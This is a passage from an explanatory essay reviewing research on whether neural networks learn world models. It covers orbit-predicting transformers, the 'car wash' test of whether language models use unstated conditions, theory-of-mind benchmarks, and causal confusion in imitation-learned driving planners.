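Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where a planet would be, but Newton's law of gravity also applied to problems the ellipses did not cover. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked which of the two a network learns from orbits alone. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

They then tested how the network learned something new. The idea is that a learner's existing model of the world shows in how it generalizes from a few examples. Someone who knows Newton's law needs very few examples of the force on a planet to work out the rest. The team trained the network further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the others, which it did poorly. They also gave it a larger set of examples and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.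 The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

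The paper also reports a small test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor, but the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. The test therefore shows that these models did not recognize gravity from a list of numbers, but it provides little evidence about whether they could apply the law when asked to.

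Liu and colleagues traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and a network needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding small random errors to the input so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes.

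These networks predicted well, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they could see. Newton's law needs only the last two positions. If rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, measured from the sun, then for a short time step Δt

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − (GM rᵢ / |rᵢ|³) Δt²

where GM sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line, as far as it moved in the last step, and the third pulls it toward the sun. When a network could see only two positions, a linear probe could read the force from it almost perfectly (R² = 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it could see 100, the probe read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998).

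The network with a long memory had learned something close to Kepler's description, and it predicted more accurately than the network that had learned something close to Newton's. But if an asteroid knocked the planet onto a new course, two positions after the impact would be enough to apply Newton's law again, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the new orbit with the old one for a long time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian kind of model copes better with unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. They also used probes without interventions, so they have not shown that either network uses the quantities they found.

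### Simulated environments and pulleys

Language models can also learn to predict what an action will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained them to simulate five text-based environments, in which an agent types an action and the model predicts the resulting state. With enough training, the models' predictions were coherent and useful. GPT-4o did 5.5 percent better on a simulated shopping site when it could first check its actions against such a model. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behavior the training data covered, which fits the taxi results. These findings leave open how the models make their predictions.

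Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, showed language models diagrams of pulley systems and asked how much each system multiplied the force of a pull. The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance. But their estimates rose and fell with the correct values, and depended on the number of ropes and pulleys, not on irrelevant details such as rope thickness.

In a second experiment, the models compared a working pulley system with unconnected parts. They chose the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 84 percent of the time, but their explanations treated both systems as connected. Robertson and Wolff infer that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that they do not use in their explanations. That may be right, but the models could also have made the same choices by relying on a visual cue that usually accompanies working pulleys.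 The researchers examined only the models' answers, so they could not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why a closed street matters

Researchers could apply the same tests to driving systems, for example to a car's record of who arrived first at a four-way stop. In a design like Waymo's, engineers can read part of the car's record of its surroundings without a probe, because one network lists the objects it has detected and the car stores a street map. They would still need to change that list to find out how much the planned path depends on it.

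When every street is open, a network that has learned only patterns in its training routes can give the same directions as a network with an accurate map. Its directions may even be better, as the network trained on shortest routes shows. A closed street reveals the difference, because finding a detour requires a system to track its position off its usual route and identify which other streets lead to the destination. The system also has to stop using the closed street, although that street was open in all its training data.

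The detour test covers only part of what happens when a street closes. The network trained on random routes could usually recover from a forced turn because its map was still correct. In a real closure the map is out of date, and this network cannot correct it. Its input is a start, a destination and a list of turns, with no way to indicate that a street is blocked. If a driver found Broadway closed and went around the block, the network might well direct the car back to Broadway from the next corner.

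A self-driving car has an advantage here because it can detect the barrier with its cameras. But the camera images have to override the stored map and the patterns learned in training, and the car has to keep avoiding the street once the barrier is out of view. Waymo's cars have failed at closed roads even though they have cameras, lidar and a detailed map. A good test would close a street the system normally uses and check the whole new route, because a legal next turn can still lead back to the barrier.

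## Whether language models apply conditions that nobody states

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Four days later, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported results for a much larger group. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 correctly chose "drive". When he asked each model ten times, five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the five, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. In nearly all the wrong answers, the reason given was that 50 meters is a short walk and walking saves fuel.

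Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose to drive. Only seven models did better. The comparison is loose because the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while each model's figure is how often that model did. A person who understands the question will probably answer it correctly every time, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same wording.

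Some right answers came from reasoning that had nothing to do with the car. The first response from Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. Its responses in the ten later runs all gave the same argument but recommended walking.

### Right answers from a habit of caution

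A model can also answer the car wash question correctly because it tends to pick the more cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this habit from attention to the unstated condition by changing one fact. In one version, the user goes to the car wash only for a gift card, so walking is fine.

Their measure, *selectivity*, uses two probabilities. One, p_A, is how often the model picks the constrained option (driving, in this case) when the condition applies. The other, p_R, is how often it picks that option after an edit has removed the condition. Selectivity is the difference:

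S = p_A − p_R

In a July 2026 test of 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the constrained option every time the condition applied, so p_A was 1.00. It still picked that option 18.4 percent of the time when the condition was removed, so its selectivity was S = 1.00 − 0.184 = 0.816. A model that always answered "drive" would also have a p_A of 1.00, but its selectivity would be 0.

Accuracy averaged over both versions is (1 + S)/2, which is 0.908 for Claude Opus 4.6. A test with only the first version would have overstated its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. For any model, the overstatement is half the difference between how often it applies absent conditions and how often it misses real ones.

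### What distance does to the answer

Before building those pairs, Li and colleagues examined seven open-weight models, whose trained weights are public, so that anyone can compute their exact probabilities. They asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and asked a similar question about going out for coffee. For each distance they calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

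which is positive when the model favors walking. For coffee, s should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, distance shouldn't matter, so a model whose decision the condition governed would have a flat line below zero.

None of the seven did. The car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. With Qwen3.5-27B at 10 meters, s was 6.1 for coffee and 2.4 for the car wash, or odds of about 446 to 1 and 11 to 1 in favor of walking. The purpose of the trip clearly affected the odds, but not enough to change the answer. This model began to favor driving to the car wash only at 1 kilometer, and to the coffee shop at 3 kilometers. Questions about a gas station and a tire shop gave similar curves.

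GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, favoring driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it does the same kind of calculation as the others and is right only because its preference for walking is weak. That somewhat understates its performance. At 10 meters, it favored walking to a coffee shop and driving to a car wash, which is the selective behavior they were looking for. Distance changed the strength of its preference for driving to the car wash but never reversed it. But its margin was small. At 10 meters, it slightly favored walking to the tire shop to have a flat tire replaced, and in Wunderlich's February test it had chosen to drive in only one of ten runs.

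Li and colleagues measured these probabilities before the models wrote anything, so the curves show an immediate inclination that may differ from a model's answer after reasoning. A broader test of free-form answers had a similar result, however. Across 14 models and 19 scenarios, accuracy was 70 percent when the misleading cue was strong, such as a very short distance, and 84 percent when it was weak.

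### One hundred pairs

The July test, CORE-100, consists of everyday choices, each written in two nearly identical versions. In one pair, the edited version replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Five trained raters judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four raters agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. Ten models then answered every question seven times.

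| Model (July 2026) | p_A, condition applies | p_R, condition removed | Selectivity S | p_A on car-wash-type items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
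| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, who scored 0.867. The uncertainty ranges of the four best models include that figure. The raters' score is somewhat too high, because the items were selected using their own judgments and pairs they disagreed on were dropped. On this test, the strongest models were about as selective as people, and the weakest were far behind.

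Every model applied absent conditions more often than it missed real ones. In practice, someone who needlessly drives a lamp across the street wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to the car wash without the car has made the trip for nothing. A developer might therefore reasonably accept some excess caution to avoid missing real conditions. But both errors count equally as evidence about understanding, because in both cases the answer doesn't fit the facts.

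The last column covers *presence* conditions, which require something to be at the destination. The models met these 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 92 percent or more for other kinds of condition, such as whether a shop offers the service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they said "drive" only 46 percent of the time. Skeptics expected models to fail on conditions that people rarely write down. This result fits that expectation, although Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

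Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, which made mistakes only on the 16 presence items, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 16 correctly. Li and colleagues warn that training on the viral question may have raised some scores. Such training can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in February, because four days is too short for a model to have learned from the online discussion.

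Older models did much worse on similar questions. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models in March. One question asked whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore when the boat needs fixing. The models averaged 40 percent on the five questions of this type. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, got none right, and the other six averaged about 53 percent. The best score on all 100 brainteasers was 80.3 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised scores by only about 3 points overall and lowered them on some kinds of question.

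Li and colleagues also tried to improve selectivity with instructions. Telling a model to list the necessary conditions before answering had raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on their earlier, less controlled test. On the new pairs, it lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04 because the model applied more conditions that weren't there. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was missing, its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Only one of the 12 main comparisons showed a reliable improvement, and it was small.

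A model can make the same mistake when grading answers. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the original condition and had it grade answers, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where that condition no longer applied. It made no mistakes when it wasn't told the condition.

### Traps among the numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem harder to notice. Its July benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, with numbers that make them look like arithmetic problems. In one, the user asks how many trips a worker will need to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and what the trips will cost, although the sand would run out of the bottom. In another, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

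The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. It carried out the request without objecting in 31.1 percent, and pointed out the problem but complied anyway in 13.5 percent. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5 percent. Eight models scored below 30 percent, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8 percent. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

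These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected items that made models fail. They tried drafts on four strong models, kept those that produced failures and reworded the ones the models solved to make the flaw harder to spot. The scoring is also strict. A reply that explains why the funnel won't work and then does the arithmetic at length counts as a failure, though some users would be content with it.

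Wu and colleagues then went back to cases in which four of the models had recognized a trap but complied. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the impossible step was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90 to 97 percent of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense and that the framing of the task suppresses it.

The conclusion is sound for those cases, but hardly surprising, since the models had already shown that they recognized the problem. The re-asking excluded failures in which a model never objected, which made up 59.7 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers. Some of those failures may reflect missing knowledge.

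An instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised the score of one model, GLM-5.1, from 25.9 to 57.4 percent. But every SaliTrap request is impossible, so the benchmark can't penalize a model for also objecting to feasible requests, which is the problem Li and colleagues identified. Part of the gain may come from the model objecting more often whether or not a request is possible, and only a matching set of possible requests could show how much.

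### Having a fact and using it

A family riddle gives a cleaner example, though from older models. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister, a fact not stated in the question. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested a June 2023 release of GPT-4 on versions of the riddle with different numbers. It was almost always right with one set of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Yet the models they tested did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer and also requires counting Alice. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did better on the riddle, but their results still varied with the numbers.

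The car wash question shows that a fact can be available to a model and have little effect on its answer. In February 2026, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 meters away (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). Without further instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 trials. It was right in 6 when the prompt included facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway. It was right in 17 when the prompt instead told it to write down the situation and the task before recommending anything. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

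This makes sense because the model produces one token at a time. Once it has written that the car must get to the car wash, every later token depends on those words as well as on "100 meters". *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo's follow-up from March, reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials with this instruction alone, but in only 0 to 30 percent of trials when the same instruction was part of a long prompt from a working product. Neither study included a version in which walking was correct, so the instruction may also have made the models more likely to say "drive" in general.

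*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (August 2026) makes this diagnosis. If it is right, we can rule out the simplest skeptical explanation, that a network trained on text lacks the fact altogether. The model would have some of the competence but fail to show it in its performance. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, its understanding would have more depth than hold, though experiments on answers alone can't confirm that.

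A skeptic can fairly reply that anyone who asks a model whether a car has to be at a car wash has already worked out which fact matters, and that this is the part Dreyfus said machines could not do. A person who wants advice can't rephrase the question to bring out a condition he has overlooked, so a model that has the fact but doesn't use it is no better for him than one that lacks it.

But this reply is now much weaker as a claim about what such systems can do at all, because the best models in July found the relevant fact unaided in nearly all of the 100 scenarios and usually ignored it when it stopped mattering. The reply still describes weaker models well, and stronger ones when a request contains many distracting details. All of these scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor by 10 points and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 4. These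 gains suggest that newer models will do better still, but don't show by how much.

### What other people know

People's beliefs are another condition that often goes unstated. In the standard test of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think, a boy puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The model has to say where he will look when he returns. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories of this type, to rule out memorization. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 had often failed a similar test about a bag of popcorn when the bag was made transparent.

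According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), leading models matched people on many such tests by October 2026, but simple format changes could still cause errors. A model may also predict someone's belief correctly but fail to act on the prediction.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives some evidence about how models solve these stories. It traces the process mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model. One group of the model's attention components tracks whether a representation still matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The first group does not seem to be specific to minds, and an out-of-date photograph poses the same problem as an out-of-date belief. A mechanism that covers both is more general than one that covers only beliefs, so this is not a defect in the model.

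*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on such inferences by having two copies of a model play a game. Each copy has a profession, and both must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one might be a baker and the other a florist, with the words "bread", "tulip", "shop" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "shop", which suits both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should pick "tulip", because the florist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, "time" is the best choice because it favors no profession.

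Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the 13 other models made that choice in only 20 to 30 percent of games, often because the player who knew more overlooked what the other didn't know. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. The test had only ten scenarios, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written. It was also the only leading model tested, so the results provide little evidence about other leading models.

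Writing down the overlooked fact seems to help here too. *PICTURE* (August 2026) reports that models often answer based on what is true instead of what the character could know. Prompting them to spell out what each character does not know improved results on false-belief questions by 7.3 percent over earlier prompting methods.

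## Whether driving models respond to causes or to correlations

The car wash question tests whether a language model uses an unstated fact. A driving model that learns by imitation has a different problem, because its camera images contain thousands of facts and nothing in the recordings marks which of them made the human driver act. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when the model learns to act on something that merely accompanies the driver's action.

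*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked for one of them.

If a driver brakes for a pedestrian and holds the pedal for three seconds, a camera taking ten images a second records 30 images of braking, and the dashboard brake light is on in about 29 of them. A network that brakes whenever the light is on gets nearly every image right, and a light in a fixed place is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. On the road, however, the network controls the brake itself. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because the car isn't braking, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. A network trained with the dashboard masked drives well because it had to find the pedestrian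 to predict the braking. In Pearl's terms, the first network learned from seeing the light, but switching the light on by hand would not have made the driver brake.

That example is hypothetical. De Haan and colleagues tested networks on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, and gave some of them the previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. All the networks learned to predict the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

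De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than an identical network without it. But when the two networks drove, the one that received the past path covered about half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, and the comparison doesn't show which cue the network relied on, but causal confusion would produce this pattern of better prediction and worse driving.

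### The copying problem

A driving network is especially likely to rely on the car's own last action. Suppose a driver repeats her last action in 980 of 1,000 recorded moments and changes it in the other 20 (these numbers are invented). A network that only copies the last action is right 98 percent of the time. A network that uses the traffic light but is wrong in 3 percent of moments is right 97 percent of the time, so training favors copying.

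If the copier controls a car stopped at a red light, it repeats its last action, which was to brake. It keeps braking after the light turns green, so the car never pulls away. On the recordings, it made 20 errors, one each time the driver changed what she was doing.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Even a network that isn't given its last action may be able to infer it from two successive camera images. Copying that action would explain why networks given more of the past sometimes drive worse while predicting actions in unseen recordings better. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples, would have made those predictions worse too.

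To check whether imitators copy their own earlier actions, Wen and colleagues trained them on six simulated robot tasks and tried to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task, and the more repetitive imitators tended to perform worse. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

A car needs past observations to judge how fast others are moving or who arrived first at a four-way stop, so removing them would create a different problem. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal summary of its observations. They penalized the imitator when the prediction was correct, except where the previous action also carried information about the correct next one. This improved performance on a variety of tasks.

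Researchers disagree about what causes this problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention a rival explanation, feedback between a system's actions and its later inputs. Under either name, they call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They also prove that no amount of data removes the shortcut in one robotics setup, where a small network learns from a human operator's interventions to correct a large model's actions. If the network receives the large model's action as input, its best solution is to cancel that action and imitate the operator from scratch. They withheld that input, and two hours of human data then raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10 to 53 percent.

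### What the recordings leave out

In the brake light example, the data included the true cause, but sometimes it is missing. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that influenced both what someone did and what happened next. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that learns to price airline tickets from past sales. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so an algorithm that doesn't account for them may conclude that charging more sells more tickets.

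A driver may pull over because of a siren, but if the recording contains only video, a model trained to imitate the driver can't learn from it to pull over for sirens. It may learn to pull over for something else that was in view, or to drift slightly toward the curb in all such scenes. More video would not help, because it would lack the siren too. Adding a microphone would help, but engineers first have to realize that sound matters. Drivers also act on what they remember about a street, which no sensor records.

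Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue that recorded human paths include personal style and small steering errors, which aren't worth learning but which imitation treats as part of the correct answer. They replaced the human's path with the center line of the lane wherever the two were close, and trained the network to avoid the predicted positions of other road users. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tasks, their system succeeded 48.6 percent of the time, far more often than the same network trained by pure imitation.

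Eye tracking can recover some of the missing reasons for a driver's actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a network to focus on the same parts of the image. The method's improvement over plain imitation was 76 percent larger than the next best method's. Gaze data can direct a network to the pedestrian instead of the dashboard, but it can't show that the driver heard a siren, and people also look at things that don't affect their driving.

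### How small errors grow

A driving model trained to imitate recorded human driving can rely on the wrong cue and still do well until its own small mistakes lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. Ross and Bagnell showed that, for this reason, the model's loss can grow with the square of a trip's length.

Suppose a trip has H steps, the car departs from the expert's behavior with probability ε at each step, and it never recovers. If every step after the mistake costs one point, a mistake at step t costs about H − t points. Adding up over the trip gives an expected loss of roughly εH²/2. With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 points for a trip of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200. If the car could always recover at once, the losses would be only 0.1 and 0.2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the general bound, up to a constant factor, as

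loss ≤ min{H, εH²}

because a trip of H steps can't lose more than H points.

Later theoretical results are mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that under the logarithmic penalty used for language models, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with their length. This assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and human drivers do not. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look easy to control. It also shows that imitation avoids this growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough, but data from smooth, careful driving are not.

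### High scores without cameras

For years, researchers compared driving models mainly on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They used *open-loop tests*, which compare a model's planned path with the path the human driver took. The model's plan does not affect its later inputs, so drift cannot build up during the test.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* that a simple network without cameras or lidar had an average error about 20 percent lower than models that used them. The network received the car's past path and its *ego status*, meaning its speed, acceleration and similar readings. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and got much the same result.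 They also tested how VAD, a well-known driving model, responded to changes in its inputs.

| Planner | Average error over 3 seconds | Paths that hit something | Paths that hit a curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego status, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
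| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, blank images and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

When the driving model VAD was given blank images, it couldn't detect anything, but the average error in its planned path grew by only 9 centimeters. When it had camera images but no ego status (data on the car's own motion, such as its speed), it did worse than a rule that always drives straight ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the nuScenes dataset, where the car is going straight in 73.9 percent of the data and usually continues to do so.

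They also treat the zero-speed result as a sign of dangerous dependence on ego status. That evidence is weaker, since a car that was actually stationary should plan a path that starts from rest, and much of the 6-meter error follows from the false speed reading. The blank-image result is stronger evidence because a planner that relied on images should have done much worse without them.

The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model responds to the road. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still useful and that the problem is the choice of scenes and measures. The curb results partly support this, since the planner without cameras hit curbs nearly twice as often as UniAD. But better scenes would not fix the lack of feedback. *Lao Siji* (2026) described attempts to adapt openpilot, an open-source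 driver-assistance system, to drive in scenes reconstructed from recordings. Among a group of related training variants, the one with a longer period of imitation had the lowest open-loop error but added the most scenes in which the car was at fault for a failure.

### Training on mistakes and their consequences

Engineers can teach a model that learns by imitation to recover from errors by altering its training data. They shift the recorded car sideways or turn it slightly, and set a path back into the lane as the correct answer. This gives the data the spread that the theory requires. They can also hide an input at random during training so that the network can't depend on it. According to Huang and colleagues, the driving model ChauffeurNet was trained with the car's own past motion hidden in this way.

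Neither technique fully solves the problem. The network in Grand Theft Auto V was trained on data that included perturbed driving, but it still drove worse with the extra history. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, hiding inputs at random helped in both control tasks but in only one of the three Atari games. Their own method trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and kept those that earned the most reward. It found the right inputs within tens of trial runs in the control tasks, but they tested it only on these simple tasks and games.

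Closed-loop reinforcement learning also lets the system act, by training it in a simulator where its actions determine what it sees next. A model that copies and never pulls away gets no reward for progress, and one that waits for the brake light hits the simulated pedestrian. *PerlAD* (2026) argues on these grounds that models can learn causes through trial and error, and reports the best results on Bench2Drive at the time. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the carmaker's own report, also found fewer collisions and more completed scenarios in simulation after such training. In *CausalDrive* (2026), a planner that had practiced crashes in a learned simulator left more time before possible collisions than planners trained only on expert driving.

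*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a network trained by imitation with one of the same design trained in simulation. When a car ahead slowed to a stop, the imitation-trained network failed to respond safely, since such moments are rare in recordings. The simulation-trained network slowed down and then steered around the stopped car. Across the whole test, its collisions happened at an average of 1.95 meters per second, against 5.27 for the imitation-trained network. A crash at the lower speed has about a seventh of the energy. The imitation-trained network still scored better on the hardest scenes, which the paper attributes to a less safe driving style.

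In *Lao Siji*, the car left its route in 3 turning scenes after closed-loop training, down from 21, and ran off the road in 6, down from 14. But the scoring program ignored traffic lights, so reward alone couldn't teach a network to stop at a red one. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so a car that stopped correctly at a red light and pulled away a little late could be hit from behind.

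### Adjusting for the context

Statisticians have a formula for separating a cause from something that usually accompanies it. Suppose cars in the next lane brake mostly at junctions, where the recorded driver also tends to slow down. An imitator may learn to slow whenever a neighbor brakes. *Backdoor adjustment* estimates the neighbor's real effect by holding the context z fixed and averaging over how common each context is:

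P(slow | do(neighbor brakes)) = Σ_z P(slow | neighbor brakes, z) × P(z)

Suppose the driver slows 80 percent of the time at junctions and 10 percent of the time elsewhere, whether or not a neighboring car brakes. If 90 percent of the neighbors' braking happens at junctions, the driver slows in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73 percent of the recorded moments when a neighbor brakes. If junctions make up 20 percent of all driving, adjusting for them gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 percent. The adjusted figure is the same when the neighbor doesn't brake, so the neighbor's braking has no effect on the driver's slowing.

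In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an approximation of this into a small version of VAD. The contexts were unlabeled, so they grouped the network's internal representations into a few typical ones, such as six for the behavior of other road users. Added components then subtract the part of each representation that the context alone predicts. On nuScenes, the share of planned paths with a collision fell from 0.44 to 0.11 percent, and the average error on turns fell from 1.07 to 0.69 meters.

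Those are open-loop results on the recordings where a network without cameras had already performed well. On Bench2Drive, where the model has to drive, its success rate rose only from 14.2 to 19.4 percent, while another recent system reached 48.6 percent. When its speed input was set to zero, the adjusted model's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 meters, compared with a rise from 0.74 to 6.94 meters for the original. Tang and colleagues have reduced some misleading associations, but the groups they found may not match the real confounders and can't include anything the sensors didn't record, such as a siren.

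### Auditing a finished planner

Researchers can check a planner for causal confusion without retraining it. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, by removing detected road users one at a time and measuring how much the planned path changed. It compared each road user's influence on the path with a physical estimate of whether that road user could matter, based on its position, speed, type and time to a possible collision. A large influence from a road user with little physical relevance is a sign of causal confusion.

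The team built a simple planner that wrongly braked for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards, then tested the audit on it in 400 artificial scenes. The audit detected 89 percent of these false dependencies, and 95 percent of its flags were correct. Flagging every object with a large influence on the planner was correct only 34 percent of the time, because it also flagged cars the planner was right to brake for.

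On 81 real images from nuScenes, physically relevant road users influenced SparseDrive's planned path about 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. SparseDrive learned by imitation, so this result counts against the view that imitation produces only accidental associations. Yet the most influential irrelevant road user in each image changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as an average relevant one (0.046). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it sets the largest of dozens of values against an average, but it still shows that physically irrelevant road users often had a substantial effect on the planned path.

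When Guo and colleagues masked the suspicious road users, the open-loop error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 meters. They take the small change as more evidence that open-loop tests can't detect causal confusion. They have not yet shown that masking improves driving, which would take a closed-loop test. The physical rule also gives little or no relevance to a stationary vehicle well to one side, so it could count caution beside a parked van as an error, even though a careful driver would slow down in case the van hides something.

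### Cummings's claims after this evidence

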